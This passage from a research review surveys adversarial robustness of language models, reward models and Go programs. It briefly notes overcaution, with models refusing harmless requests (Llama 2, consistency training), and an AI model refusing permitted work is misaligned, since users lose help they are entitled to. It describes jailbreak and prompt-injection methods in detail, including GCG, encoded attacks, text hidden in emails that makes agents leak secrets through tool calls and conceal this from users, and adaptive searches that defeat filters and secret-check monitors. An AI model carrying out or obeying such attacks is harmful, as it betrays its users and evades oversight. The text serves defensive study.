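These three results are weak evidence. Each line rests on only three or four methods, and each method's scores appear in several pairs, so the points are far from independent. The rescaling also gives a 4-point spread on one dataset the same weight as a 23-point spread on another. For the three conditions that all four datasets share (no repair, rewriting and the original hierarchy method), the published accuracies alone give ordinary correlations of about 0.01, −0.60 and 0.08. Mixtral's positive result is then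 close to the neutral one. The negative result comes largely from the hierarchy method, which greatly reduced Llama 2 13B's accuracy on attacks but improved it on product reviews. Yang and colleagues warn that one benchmark strongly influenced this result.

The samples are also small. The margin of error is roughly five points either way for an accuracy of about 75 per cent on 300 reviews, and eight points for an accuracy of about 20 per cent on 100 medical cases. Apart from the misprint, only one change in the last two columns of the table is larger than its margin.

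The results for each attack help explain what happened to Mixtral. Without rewriting, it scored between 83 and 91 per cent on four of the five attack types and 49 per cent on the fifth, which rephrases the text. Rewriting raised the fifth score to 66 per cent but cut the others to between 60 and 75. Yang and colleagues noticed that the rewriting models often made a sentence more neutral or positive unless it was explicitly negative. That fits Mixtral's errors. With rewriting, it recognised 91 per cent of the positive sentences, up from 65, but only 64 per cent of its "positive" verdicts were right, down from 90. The rewriting was apparently changing the meaning of the text.

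The test of transfer also had limitations. On the adversarial datasets, Yang and colleagues told the rewriting model to correct the alterations and showed it examples of them. A real defender may not have examples of the next attack. Also, nobody adjusted these attacks to get past the rewriting.

Later studies of jailbreaks also disagree about rewriting. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, used a second language model to rewrite requests in a neutral style, which significantly reduced jailbreak success. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the effect of a paraphrasing defence varied greatly between two models. Attacks on Mistral-7B may have succeeded more often when the defence was used, though this result is provisional.

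Panda and Rai's attack also shows that ordinary variation can be used against a model. They rewrote harmful requests in eleven styles, such as fearful or curious, and tested them on 16 models. Changing the style raised jailbreak success by up to 57 percentage points. In a paraphrase benchmark, a change of tone would count as harmless variety, but an attacker can try several tones and keep the one that works.

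### What older comparisons found

Yang and colleagues took Flipkart and DDXPlus from an earlier study, *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023). That study compared the first version of ChatGPT with nine other models on six adversarial tasks and the two unfamiliar datasets. ChatGPT had the lowest error rate on every adversarial task, came first on DDXPlus and tied for first on Flipkart.

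The study's "attack success rate" is the share of items on a fixed list that a model gets wrong, so random guessing scores 50 per cent on a task with two answers. ChatGPT got 39.9 per cent of the altered film-review sentences wrong, and 55.3 per cent of the items in ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to trick models. Five of the ten models did worse than guessing on average across the six tasks.

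These results give the prediction claim some support. Across the ten models, average accuracy on the adversarial tasks correlates at 0.55 with the score on Flipkart and at 0.83 with the score on DDXPlus. But these correlations aren't adjusted for ordinary accuracy, and that adjustment mattered a great deal in the comparisons of image models.

There are also clear exceptions among the ten. DeBERTa-L, a much smaller model, matched ChatGPT on Flipkart but got 66.9 per cent of the altered film-review sentences wrong, more than any other model. Two versions of GPT-3 had almost the same scores on unfamiliar data, but one got 28.2 per cent of the altered question pairs wrong and the other 55.1 per cent. (There were only 78 pairs, so part of that gap may be chance.)

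*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) is a broader study that gives reasons to distrust some of the benchmarks themselves. It tested more than 20 models using new domains and challenge sets, checklists, contrast sets and attacks. The researchers trained 19 of the models, which had between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, for particular tasks.

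Fourteen common combinations of training data and unfamiliar test data were no longer difficult. On each, at least one model scored above 90 per cent on familiar data and lost no more than 3 points on the unfamiliar data. Other tests were much harder for similar models. All 19 models trained to spot duplicate questions scored above 89 per cent on the standard test, but none scored above 95 per cent on even half of the 53 checklist tests. Among models that were accurate on familiar data, the best scored only 49.6 per cent on the hardest round of ANLI. A developer could therefore call the same model robust or fragile depending on the benchmark, even with no attacker involved.

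Gupta and colleagues also questioned how researchers count successful attacks. The usual method counts a success whenever an edit changes a correct answer into a different one. But an edit that turns "good" into "bad" ought to change the answer. They therefore required that the edit preserve the right answer, and that it get past a detector trained to recognise attacks:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x') \ne y(x),\; y(x') = y(x),\; D(x') = \text{real}\big].$$

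Here C is the set of texts the model originally classifies correctly, x′ is the edited version of text x, f is the model's answer, y is the right answer and D is the detector's verdict. In one case, an attack's success rate fell from 94.9 to 6 per cent.

Both figures can mislead. The higher one includes edits that changed the meaning. For three of the five attacks on a sentence-comparison task, GPT-4 labelled about 40 per cent of edits as changing the right answer, though Gupta and colleagues estimate that its labels were wrong 10 to 20 per cent of the time. The lower figure comes from the attack they had used to train the detector. The attack programs did not take the detector into account when searching for edits that fooled the classifier. An adaptive attacker would look for edits that fool both.

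These results no longer measure how well current models perform, since newer systems are far better at the tasks involved. Invalid edits are still a problem. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on text and images, also excludes many apparent successes after checking whether the right answer has changed. The old datasets are still in use too. *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of safety tests, measures adversarial robustness with AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, but scores resistance to jailbreaks and performance on unfamiliar data separately.

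### Recent models on fixed lists

Recent models are not fully robust to ordinary variation either. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, lost about as much accuracy as open models when the benchmark altered words in a question or added context to it. Paraphrases did comparatively little harm and occasionally improved the open models' scores. The study ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in many tests, so the GPT-5 results probably understate what that model can do.

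*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used fixed lists of jailbreaks to compare models trained on 25 different mixtures of data. Models with higher average scores on ten standard benchmarks tended to be less vulnerable, but the correlation was only −0.41, so in a linear fit the scores explain about 17 per cent of the variation in vulnerability. Even models trained on the same mixture differed in which prompts broke them, with a correlation of 0.81 across prompts. A list of jailbreaks collected on one model will therefore miss some weaknesses of another model trained on the same mixture.

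### Training models to answer consistently

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer when an irrelevant part of a prompt changes. For example, a model should say that the capital of Australia is Canberra even if the user remarks that it must be Sydney. Models often go along with such remarks, which is called sycophancy. A jailbreak can be seen as a similar problem, in which the irrelevant part is a role-play story or other text added around a harmful request.

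Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried two versions of consistency training on Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the simpler one, the model answers the clean prompt and is then trained to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. Nobody has to write the correct answers, but the model must already behave well on the clean prompt. The other version trains the model's internal activations on the wrapped prompt to match those on the clean one.

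The training data for jailbreaks already contained attacks. Irpan and colleagues disguised harmful requests with role play, extra text or long lists of innocent requests, and kept between 830 and 1,330 cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. Training on these cases is closer to adversarial training on a fixed set than to training on ordinary varied inputs, so the results can't show that general robustness produces resistance to jailbreaks.

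The simpler version cut the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent on one test set. The tests included both jailbreaks seen in training and new ones, but they were not adaptive. The model also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked suspicious. On average across two jailbreak test sets and two harmless ones, the simpler version allowed 5.7 per cent of jailbreaks and answered 75.5 per cent of harmless requests, while the activation version allowed 38.1 per cent and answered 88.3 per cent.

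Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, did use an adaptive attacker. In their version, the model writes its own response to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model scores it as if it were a response to the clean prompt. For each token yₜ, training reduces the gap

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

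where π_θ is the model in training, π_T the frozen copy, x̃ the wrapped prompt, x the clean prompt and y_{<t} the response so far. If the model starts to comply with a disguised request, the frozen copy gives that response a low probability, because it would have refused the plain request. The model thus gets corrected on mistakes it currently makes, instead of copying answers collected before training.

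The training pairs again contained jailbreaks, this time for 100 harmful requests. Han and colleagues tested three models on 100 different requests, first with a fixed set of jailbreaks. These succeeded for 32 to 38 per cent of the requests against models without consistency training, and for at most 4 per cent after either the older or the newer form of it. They then trained a separate attacking model against each target, rewarding the attacker when the target gave a harmful response. These attackers succeeded on an average of 97 per cent of requests against the models without consistency training, about 5 per cent after the older form and close to zero after the newer one.

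The figure for the older training is uncertain because the paper reports it inconsistently. The attacker's success rate is about 5 per cent in the detailed results, but the abstract implies 13 per cent and the introduction gives 87 per cent. The attacker was also a fairly small model with a limited number of training rounds, so a stronger one might do better. Even so, this is much better evidence of protection than a fixed list could give. It supports training on attacks, but doesn't show whether training on ordinary variety would have had the same effect.

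Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They trained Gemma 3 27B on one problem at a time and then tested it on the others. The training against sycophancy used only questions in which a user suggests an answer, with no jailbreaks. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply, and the score is how much this increases the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests.

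| Training | Sycophancy (untrained = 1) | Jailbreak success | Extra compliance from prefill attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Against sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Against jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| For calm after repeated rejection | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Training against sycophancy almost eliminated it and made prefill attacks less effective, but hardly changed the success rate of jailbreaks. Training on jailbreaks did not lower that rate either, which makes the result weaker evidence against transfer. All the results come from one model and fixed tests, and the sycophancy training used a different form of consistency training from the training on prefill attacks and jailbreaks.

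Training a model to stay steady under one kind of pressure can make it easier to attack (last row of the table). Gautam and colleagues trained a model to remain calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers, and jailbreak success rose from 49 to 87 per cent. They suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which helps with a dissatisfied user but is harmful when the model should refuse.

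## Model size, general capability and resistance to attack

If improving a model's general capability also made it harder to attack, developers could avoid much of the work of defending it. Language models improve at most tasks as they grow, and recognising manipulation could be one of them. Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger image models failed less often, but nobody in their tests searched for a particular model's errors.

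### Larger classifiers

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran such searches against language models of very different sizes. They mainly used Pythia, a family of ten models that share a design and training data and range from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters in the versions tested. They also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

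The researchers turned most of the models into classifiers with two possible answers, because even a tiny model can do such tasks well and a wrong answer is easy to recognise. The six tasks were spotting spam, judging film reviews, judging whether a chatbot's reply was helpful, judging whether it was harmless, checking whether two passwords matched, and checking which of two words was longer. Three attacks added a short string to the end of the input. The simplest tried random strings until one worked. BEAST, a black-box attack, built a string piece by piece and kept the most promising candidates. GCG, a white-box attack, used the model's gradients to improve the string. An attack's success rate is the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack that the model got wrong after it.

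Larger models resisted attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, size gave no protection, although accuracy on unaltered inputs rose with size from about 88 to 96 per cent. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

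Howe and colleagues found that larger models were consistently more robust on only one task, refusing harmful questions. For that task, they used the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had already had safety training. They suggest that the larger models had learnt more from it.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found no steady benefit from size either. They tested three reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to help train it. In one test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted the attack as successful if the score rose. In the others, a program edited a bad answer for up to 512 steps, stopping early if it outscored the good one.

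| Attack success rate (%) | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 0.46 | 0.56 | 2.01 |
| Simple character and word edits | 86.0 | 57.3 | 84.0 |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | 86.3 | 68.3 | 88.0 |
| Word swaps suggested by a language model | 95.0 | 89.7 | 93.7 |

The success rate of inserted sentences rose with model size, but the middle-sized model resisted the edits best. Three models are too few to establish a trend. The inserted sentences were random, so the first row measures general robustness more than resistance to an attacker.

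Targeted training made a much bigger difference than size. On another reward model with 3 billion parameters, training on inserted sentences cut the success rate of such insertions from 2.33 to 0.03 per cent. Tamber and colleagues also show that a weak search can easily exaggerate such gains. They trained a document-retrieval model to resist simple edits. A search of up to 128 steps then succeeded 9 per cent of the time, but a wider search of up to 512 steps succeeded 78 per cent.

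### Spending on attack and on defence

Larger models seem to learn more from each example of an attack. In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attack 200 inputs, add the results to a pool, and train the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they still needed more computation in total because each round takes more computation in a larger model.

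Attackers also benefit from more computation. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation, A, an attacker needed to reach a 2 per cent success rate after the defender had spent D on adversarial training. For a model of a given size, the relationship was roughly

$$A = c\,D^{s},$$

with s below 1 for every size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would only force the attacker to spend twice as much. When both sides double their spending, the attacker therefore gains.

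The constant c rises with model size, though, so attacking a large enough model might eventually take more computation than defending it. This is an extrapolation from small classifiers and a few attacks. Part of the rise occurs because each query to a larger model takes more computation, even if the attack needs no more attempts.

Howe and colleagues also changed the attack after training. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, whatever their size. When GCG placed its string near the end of the input instead of at the very end, the larger models kept most of their protection, more than the smaller ones did. When it placed the string at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

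Training against random strings helped much less. It reduced GCG's success rate against small models from above 95 per cent to below 75 per cent, and the reduction was even smaller for larger models. As in the image experiments, training on random changes gave only limited protection against changes found by search.

### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games.

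The opponent is a poor player that loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones, because KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger until it is too late to save it. Human experts have learnt this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs. The opponent found the strategy by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query the copy's response to any position but had no access to its weights.

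Such a weakness should be easy to fix in Go, because an attacker can only make legal moves and people can quickly teach beginners to avoid the trap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer added positions from the known attack to its training games, and the improved program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further, with 8 per cent of the computation used for the defence, and its win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

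For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final program beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5 per cent as much computation as the program still won 81 per cent of games against it. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, to test whether the original design caused the weakness. The new program played at the level of top human players but lost 78 per cent of its games to an attacker trained against it.

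The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games did so when the program examined 512 positions per move, already more than it needs for superhuman play. At 4,096 positions, the attacker won only 4 per cent, and training it further did not help. The original attacker had won 97 per cent against the undefended program at the same setting. During the nine rounds, training the attackers also took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

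KataGo therefore still made errors that a much weaker player could exploit, despite its exceptional average performance, and training on known examples did not remove them all. The comparison with language models is imperfect because KataGo learns mostly by playing against itself, which Tseng and colleagues suspect gives it too little variety. A program trained against many kinds of opponent might do better. KataGo also loses by misjudging a position, whereas the hijacked email assistant obeyed the wrong person.

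### Better at following hostile instructions

A more capable language model can be better at recognising manipulation. It may recognise a harmful request despite the story around it, or notice that an instruction in an email has nothing to do with what the user asked. But the same abilities can also make the model easier to attack.

An encoded attack only works if the model can decode it. Earlier attacks of this kind relied on codes that some models knew and others didn't, so their success differed sharply between models, according to *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024). The paper's method instead teaches the model a new code within the prompt. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, it succeeded on 86.3 per cent of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A weaker model might have resisted only because it could not learn the code.

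Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report a similar problem at Google DeepMind, where models that were better at following instructions were in some cases easier to attack. They warn developers not to mistake a model's failure to follow instructions for security.

In their test, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contains the attacker's text. A secret, such as a passport number, appears elsewhere in the conversation. The attack succeeds only if Gemini finds the secret and sends it to the attacker through a correctly written call to one of its tools. A less capable model could fail at any of these steps without recognising the attack.

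The attacker did not know the secret and had to use the same text in many conversations. For each secret and tool tested, at least one of three automated attacks found a text that worked in more than 70 per cent of 500 new conversations with a version of Gemini 2.0 that had no defences against prompt injection. The test did not include the further safeguards in the publicly available Gemini.

Shi and colleagues responded by training Gemini 2.5 on attacks rather than relying on the newer model's greater general ability. They report that adversarial training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, but that it isn't enough on its own.

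### When the attacker is also a model

Attackers can use language models too, so progress in AI helps both sides. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in more than 600 pairings of models, with one model writing jailbreaks and the other as the target. The researchers first removed the attacking models' safety training so that those models would not refuse the task.

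Each attacker tried to get answers to 50 HarmBench requests, using up to four methods that imitate human persuasion. For each pair of attacker and target, the success rate is the share of requests for which at least one of up to 25 attempts worked, using the best method for that pair. Panfilov and colleagues measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

More capable models were better attackers, and more capable targets were usually harder to break. To combine the two effects, Panfilov and colleagues defined the capability gap as

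$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

where a is the attacker's score on the exam and t is the target's. They then fitted the success rate, r, with

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} = k\delta + b.$$

The typical values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. If the attacker and the target both score 62 per cent on the exam, the formula gives a success rate of 31 per cent. If the target scores 85 per cent instead, the rate falls to 5 per cent. If the attacker scores 85 per cent and the target scores 62 per cent, the rate is 80 per cent.

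This is some of the best evidence that more capable models tend to resist attack better. It also implies that a model becomes less secure after release, because its own score stays the same while attackers get access to better models. A developer who tests a model once will therefore tend to overestimate how long it will stay safe.

Four early Llama models were much more robust than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the models' safety training was responsible. Llama 2 was known for refusing even harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models were more capable but lacked this extra robustness. Training can evidently matter more than capability, and the general trend may partly reflect better safety training in newer models.

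Panfilov and colleagues also used the formula to forecast how human attackers would fare. They assumed that a person would score 89.8 per cent on the exam. The formula then gives that person an 11 per cent success rate against a model that scores 95 per cent. But the forecast depends on attackers continuing to use the same kinds of methods. People can discover new ones and reuse them, and an exam score may be a poor measure of a person's skill at attacking models. The experiments covered only jailbreaks, so they don't show whether more capable models also resist instructions hidden in emails.

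### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tested this with human attackers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, most of them from 2025, and 8,648 succeeded.

The competition had 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved agents using tools such as email or shopping services, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents operating a computer through its screen. In each, the participant wrote text for a single place an attacker might control, such as a product review or a comment in a file. The text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in nearly all the scenarios, hide what had happened from the user in its final reply. For example, an agent might mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave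 it out of its summary.

Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, but they had only one turn to influence it. The organisers asked for companies' extra filters to be switched off, so the results apply to the models and not the complete products.

Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results are less reassuring when counted by scenario. Of the 37 scenarios in the main results, which exclude four trial scenarios, participants broke 13 at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

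Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario, and participants broke 35 per cent of the scenarios. If every attempt had had the same 0.5 per cent chance of success, they would have broken about 80 per cent. The model's weaknesses were therefore concentrated in particular scenarios, and an attacker who found one of these would have had much better odds than average.

Dziemian and colleagues compared the success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack. In a linear fit, capability would explain about 10 per cent of the variation. The correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.299), and with only 13 models the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.74 and 0.29. The results are therefore consistent with a strong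 link between capability and robustness, or a weak link in the opposite direction.

Individual models suggest that the developer matters more than capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better, with attack success rates of 1.3 per cent for Haiku 4.5, 1.0 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. These models presumably had similar safety training, so the ranking fits Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models learn more from such training.

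The competition was not a controlled comparison. Participants could choose which models and scenarios to attack, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity. Someone who found a successful attack could keep submitting variations of it, which would raise the attack success rate against that model. The organisers reduced some of the bias by hiding the models' names and removing exact duplicates. Most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, but these groups may have differed in skill and persistence. Three models could not process images, so they did not face the computer-use scenarios, and GPT-5.1 joined only for the second half.

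Dziemian and colleagues compared the models on the same attacks by trying 2,679 successful ones on every model that could process them. Claude Opus 4.5 again did best, with 2.5 per cent of the attacks succeeding, and Qwen3 VL 235B did worst, with 53 per cent. The rate was 16 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, and 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That comparison favours the newer model, because 344 of the attacks had been written for the older one and none for the newer.

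How often an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had already beaten. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, but those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test set collected only on Qwen3 VL 235B would therefore have made Claude Opus 4.5 look invulnerable.

### More time to reason

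Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This could help a model recognize that an instruction came from an email and not from the user. Panfilov and colleagues cite Zaremba and colleagues (2025), who found that attacks succeeded less often when models used more computation for reasoning.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's saved attacks on two versions of Kimi K2, 30 per cent worked on the version that reasons first and 35 per cent on the version that doesn't. The set included 211 attacks that had originally beaten the reasoning version and none chosen for beating the other, so the real benefit of reasoning may be larger. However, each attack ran only once on each version, and Kimi K2 was the only model tested both ways.

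Reasoning doesn't guarantee security. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the competition even though it was one of the few run with reasoning switched on. The most successful of 27 attack strategies was to insert text that imitated the model's own reasoning, which worked in 4.3 per cent of attempts. Most models had reasoning switched off, so it is unclear how well this strategy works on models that reason.

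Researchers have tested the same idea for longer in Go, where a program can examine more positions before it moves. Examining more positions nearly eliminated KataGo's losses to the attacker trained after the nine rounds. But another attacker still beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56 per cent of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, about a thousand times as many as it needs to play at a superhuman level.

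## Language model defences tested by attackers who adapt

Developers usually defend a model by adding protective instructions, training it on known attacks or putting filters around it. They often then test the result on previously collected attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, tested twelve such defences with attacks adapted to each one. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

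### A loop of propose, score, select and update

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by how close each brings the system to the attacker's goal, selects the most promising, and updates the method that produces the next candidates. They ran this loop in four ways, which need different levels of access to the system.

Gradient search needs white-box access. It is the text counterpart of PGD, but the attacker has to replace whole tokens instead of changing them slightly, and the gradient predicts the effect of a replacement only roughly. GCG, the standard method, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimise about 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable and used GCG against only one defence.

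In the reinforcement learning attack, another language model learns to write the attacks. It has no safety training, and it receives the part of the published paper that explains how the defence works. It proposes a text, receives the system's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session and 32 sessions per target. Training then adjusts its weights so that high-scoring approaches become more likely. The scores rely partly on the probabilities the target gives to particular words, so the attacker needs access to more than the target's final text.

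Evolutionary search can work from the system's outputs alone. A program keeps a pool of earlier attempts, and in each round Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight new candidates based on some of them. Another model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, because a record of only success or failure would give the program no way to rank attempts before the first success. Each search had a limit of 800 queries.

The fourth method was a competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

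An automated score can rise even when an attack exposes no real weakness in the defence. In one case, the attacking model learnt to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the attacks by hand.

### Results for four types of defence

Eight of the twelve defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks such as managing a calendar. The table covers seven of them. The success rates are shares of 80 test cases (fewer for Protect AI), each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The median number of queries excludes cases where the search failed.

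| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Static attack success, Gemini (%) | Search success, Gemini (%) | Median queries, Gemini | Search success, GPT-5 Mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 13 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 14 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 14 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 30 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 46 | 49 |
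| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 21 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 22 | 56 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 20 | 71 |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are prompting defences, which change only the text given to the model. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that the attack success rate against them rose from as low as 1 per cent with static attacks to above 95 per cent with search-based attacks.

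Both of those figures depend on the model. The 1 per cent comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly reduced the success of even the static attack. On GPT-5 Mini, search succeeded in 47 per cent of cases with Spotlighting and 75 per cent without a defence. That difference is hard to attribute to chance with 80 cases, so Spotlighting may have given this model some protection, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences offer none. They also tested RPO, which optimises a protective prompt against jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning defeated it on 98 per cent of HarmBench requests, and gradient search did so on 96 per cent.

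Defences based on training did no better. Meta SecAlign let through 2 per cent of AgentDojo's static attacks but 96 per cent of attacks found by search. StruQ, another model trained against prompt injection, failed in every case tested, and Circuit Breakers, which trains models against jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request.

The four filters in the table (Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor) try to detect hostile text before the model acts on it. At least three of them are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. The search had access to each filter's confidence score. Many of the texts that got through looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but Gemini completed barely half as many tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues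 still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

The remaining defences rely on a secret check. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. Attackers used reinforcement learning to find texts that passed the check and still made the main model perform a different task, which it did with over 80 per cent accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since those actions must have come from the untrusted text.

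Nasr and colleagues tested MELON against attackers with and without knowledge of the defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, search succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without that knowledge and 95 per cent with it. Keeping the design secret would therefore have helped a little, but most attacks would still have succeeded.

People were at least as effective as the programs. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios attempted by both, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares hundreds of people with one run of a program. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

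Later tests show the same gap between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used attackers that watch how the defended system behaves and revise their text. On a small Qwen model, static attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time.

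A low attack success rate on a static test may reflect the model's own resistance rather than the defence. AgentDojo's static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have scored a perfect zero. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, found the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the static attack succeeded against the undefended model only 0.3 per cent of the time. Its generated attacks had substantial success rates against most defences that had stopped the static attack. They occasionally did worse than the static attack, mainly against weak defences, because *AutoDojo* requires every new attack to differ from the known ones.

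### Why training on known attacks did not cover new ones

Training a model on many different attacks rewards it only for handling the examples it sees, so it does not necessarily learn to refuse similar attacks. If most of the examples share a tone, a format or a position in the text, the model can do well by recognising that feature. The attacker then looks for a text without it. Many of the successful attacks on the trained models imitated the system's own instructions, which the models had learnt to follow.

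Adding more examples helps only if they cover the strategies an attacker will use. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* identifies gaps in that coverage as one of two recurring causes of failure. The other is that defences judge each piece of incoming text by itself instead of checking whether the agent's actions still serve the user's task. An instruction to email a colleague may be harmless in one conversation and steal data in another, so checking it against a list of suspicious texts can't show whether it is an attack.

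Researchers working on image models had already learnt that training a model on attacks computed in advance doesn't protect it against new ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when the attack ran inside the training loop, and then only against the types of attack that the loop searched over.

### What this implies about ordinary variety

New attacks resemble known attacks much more closely than they resemble typos or unfamiliar file formats. If robustness to known attacks often fails to extend to adaptive ones, then robustness to harmless variation is even weaker evidence that a model will withstand adaptive attacks. An assistant's high score on misspelled emails should do little to reassure a company worried about hostile emails.

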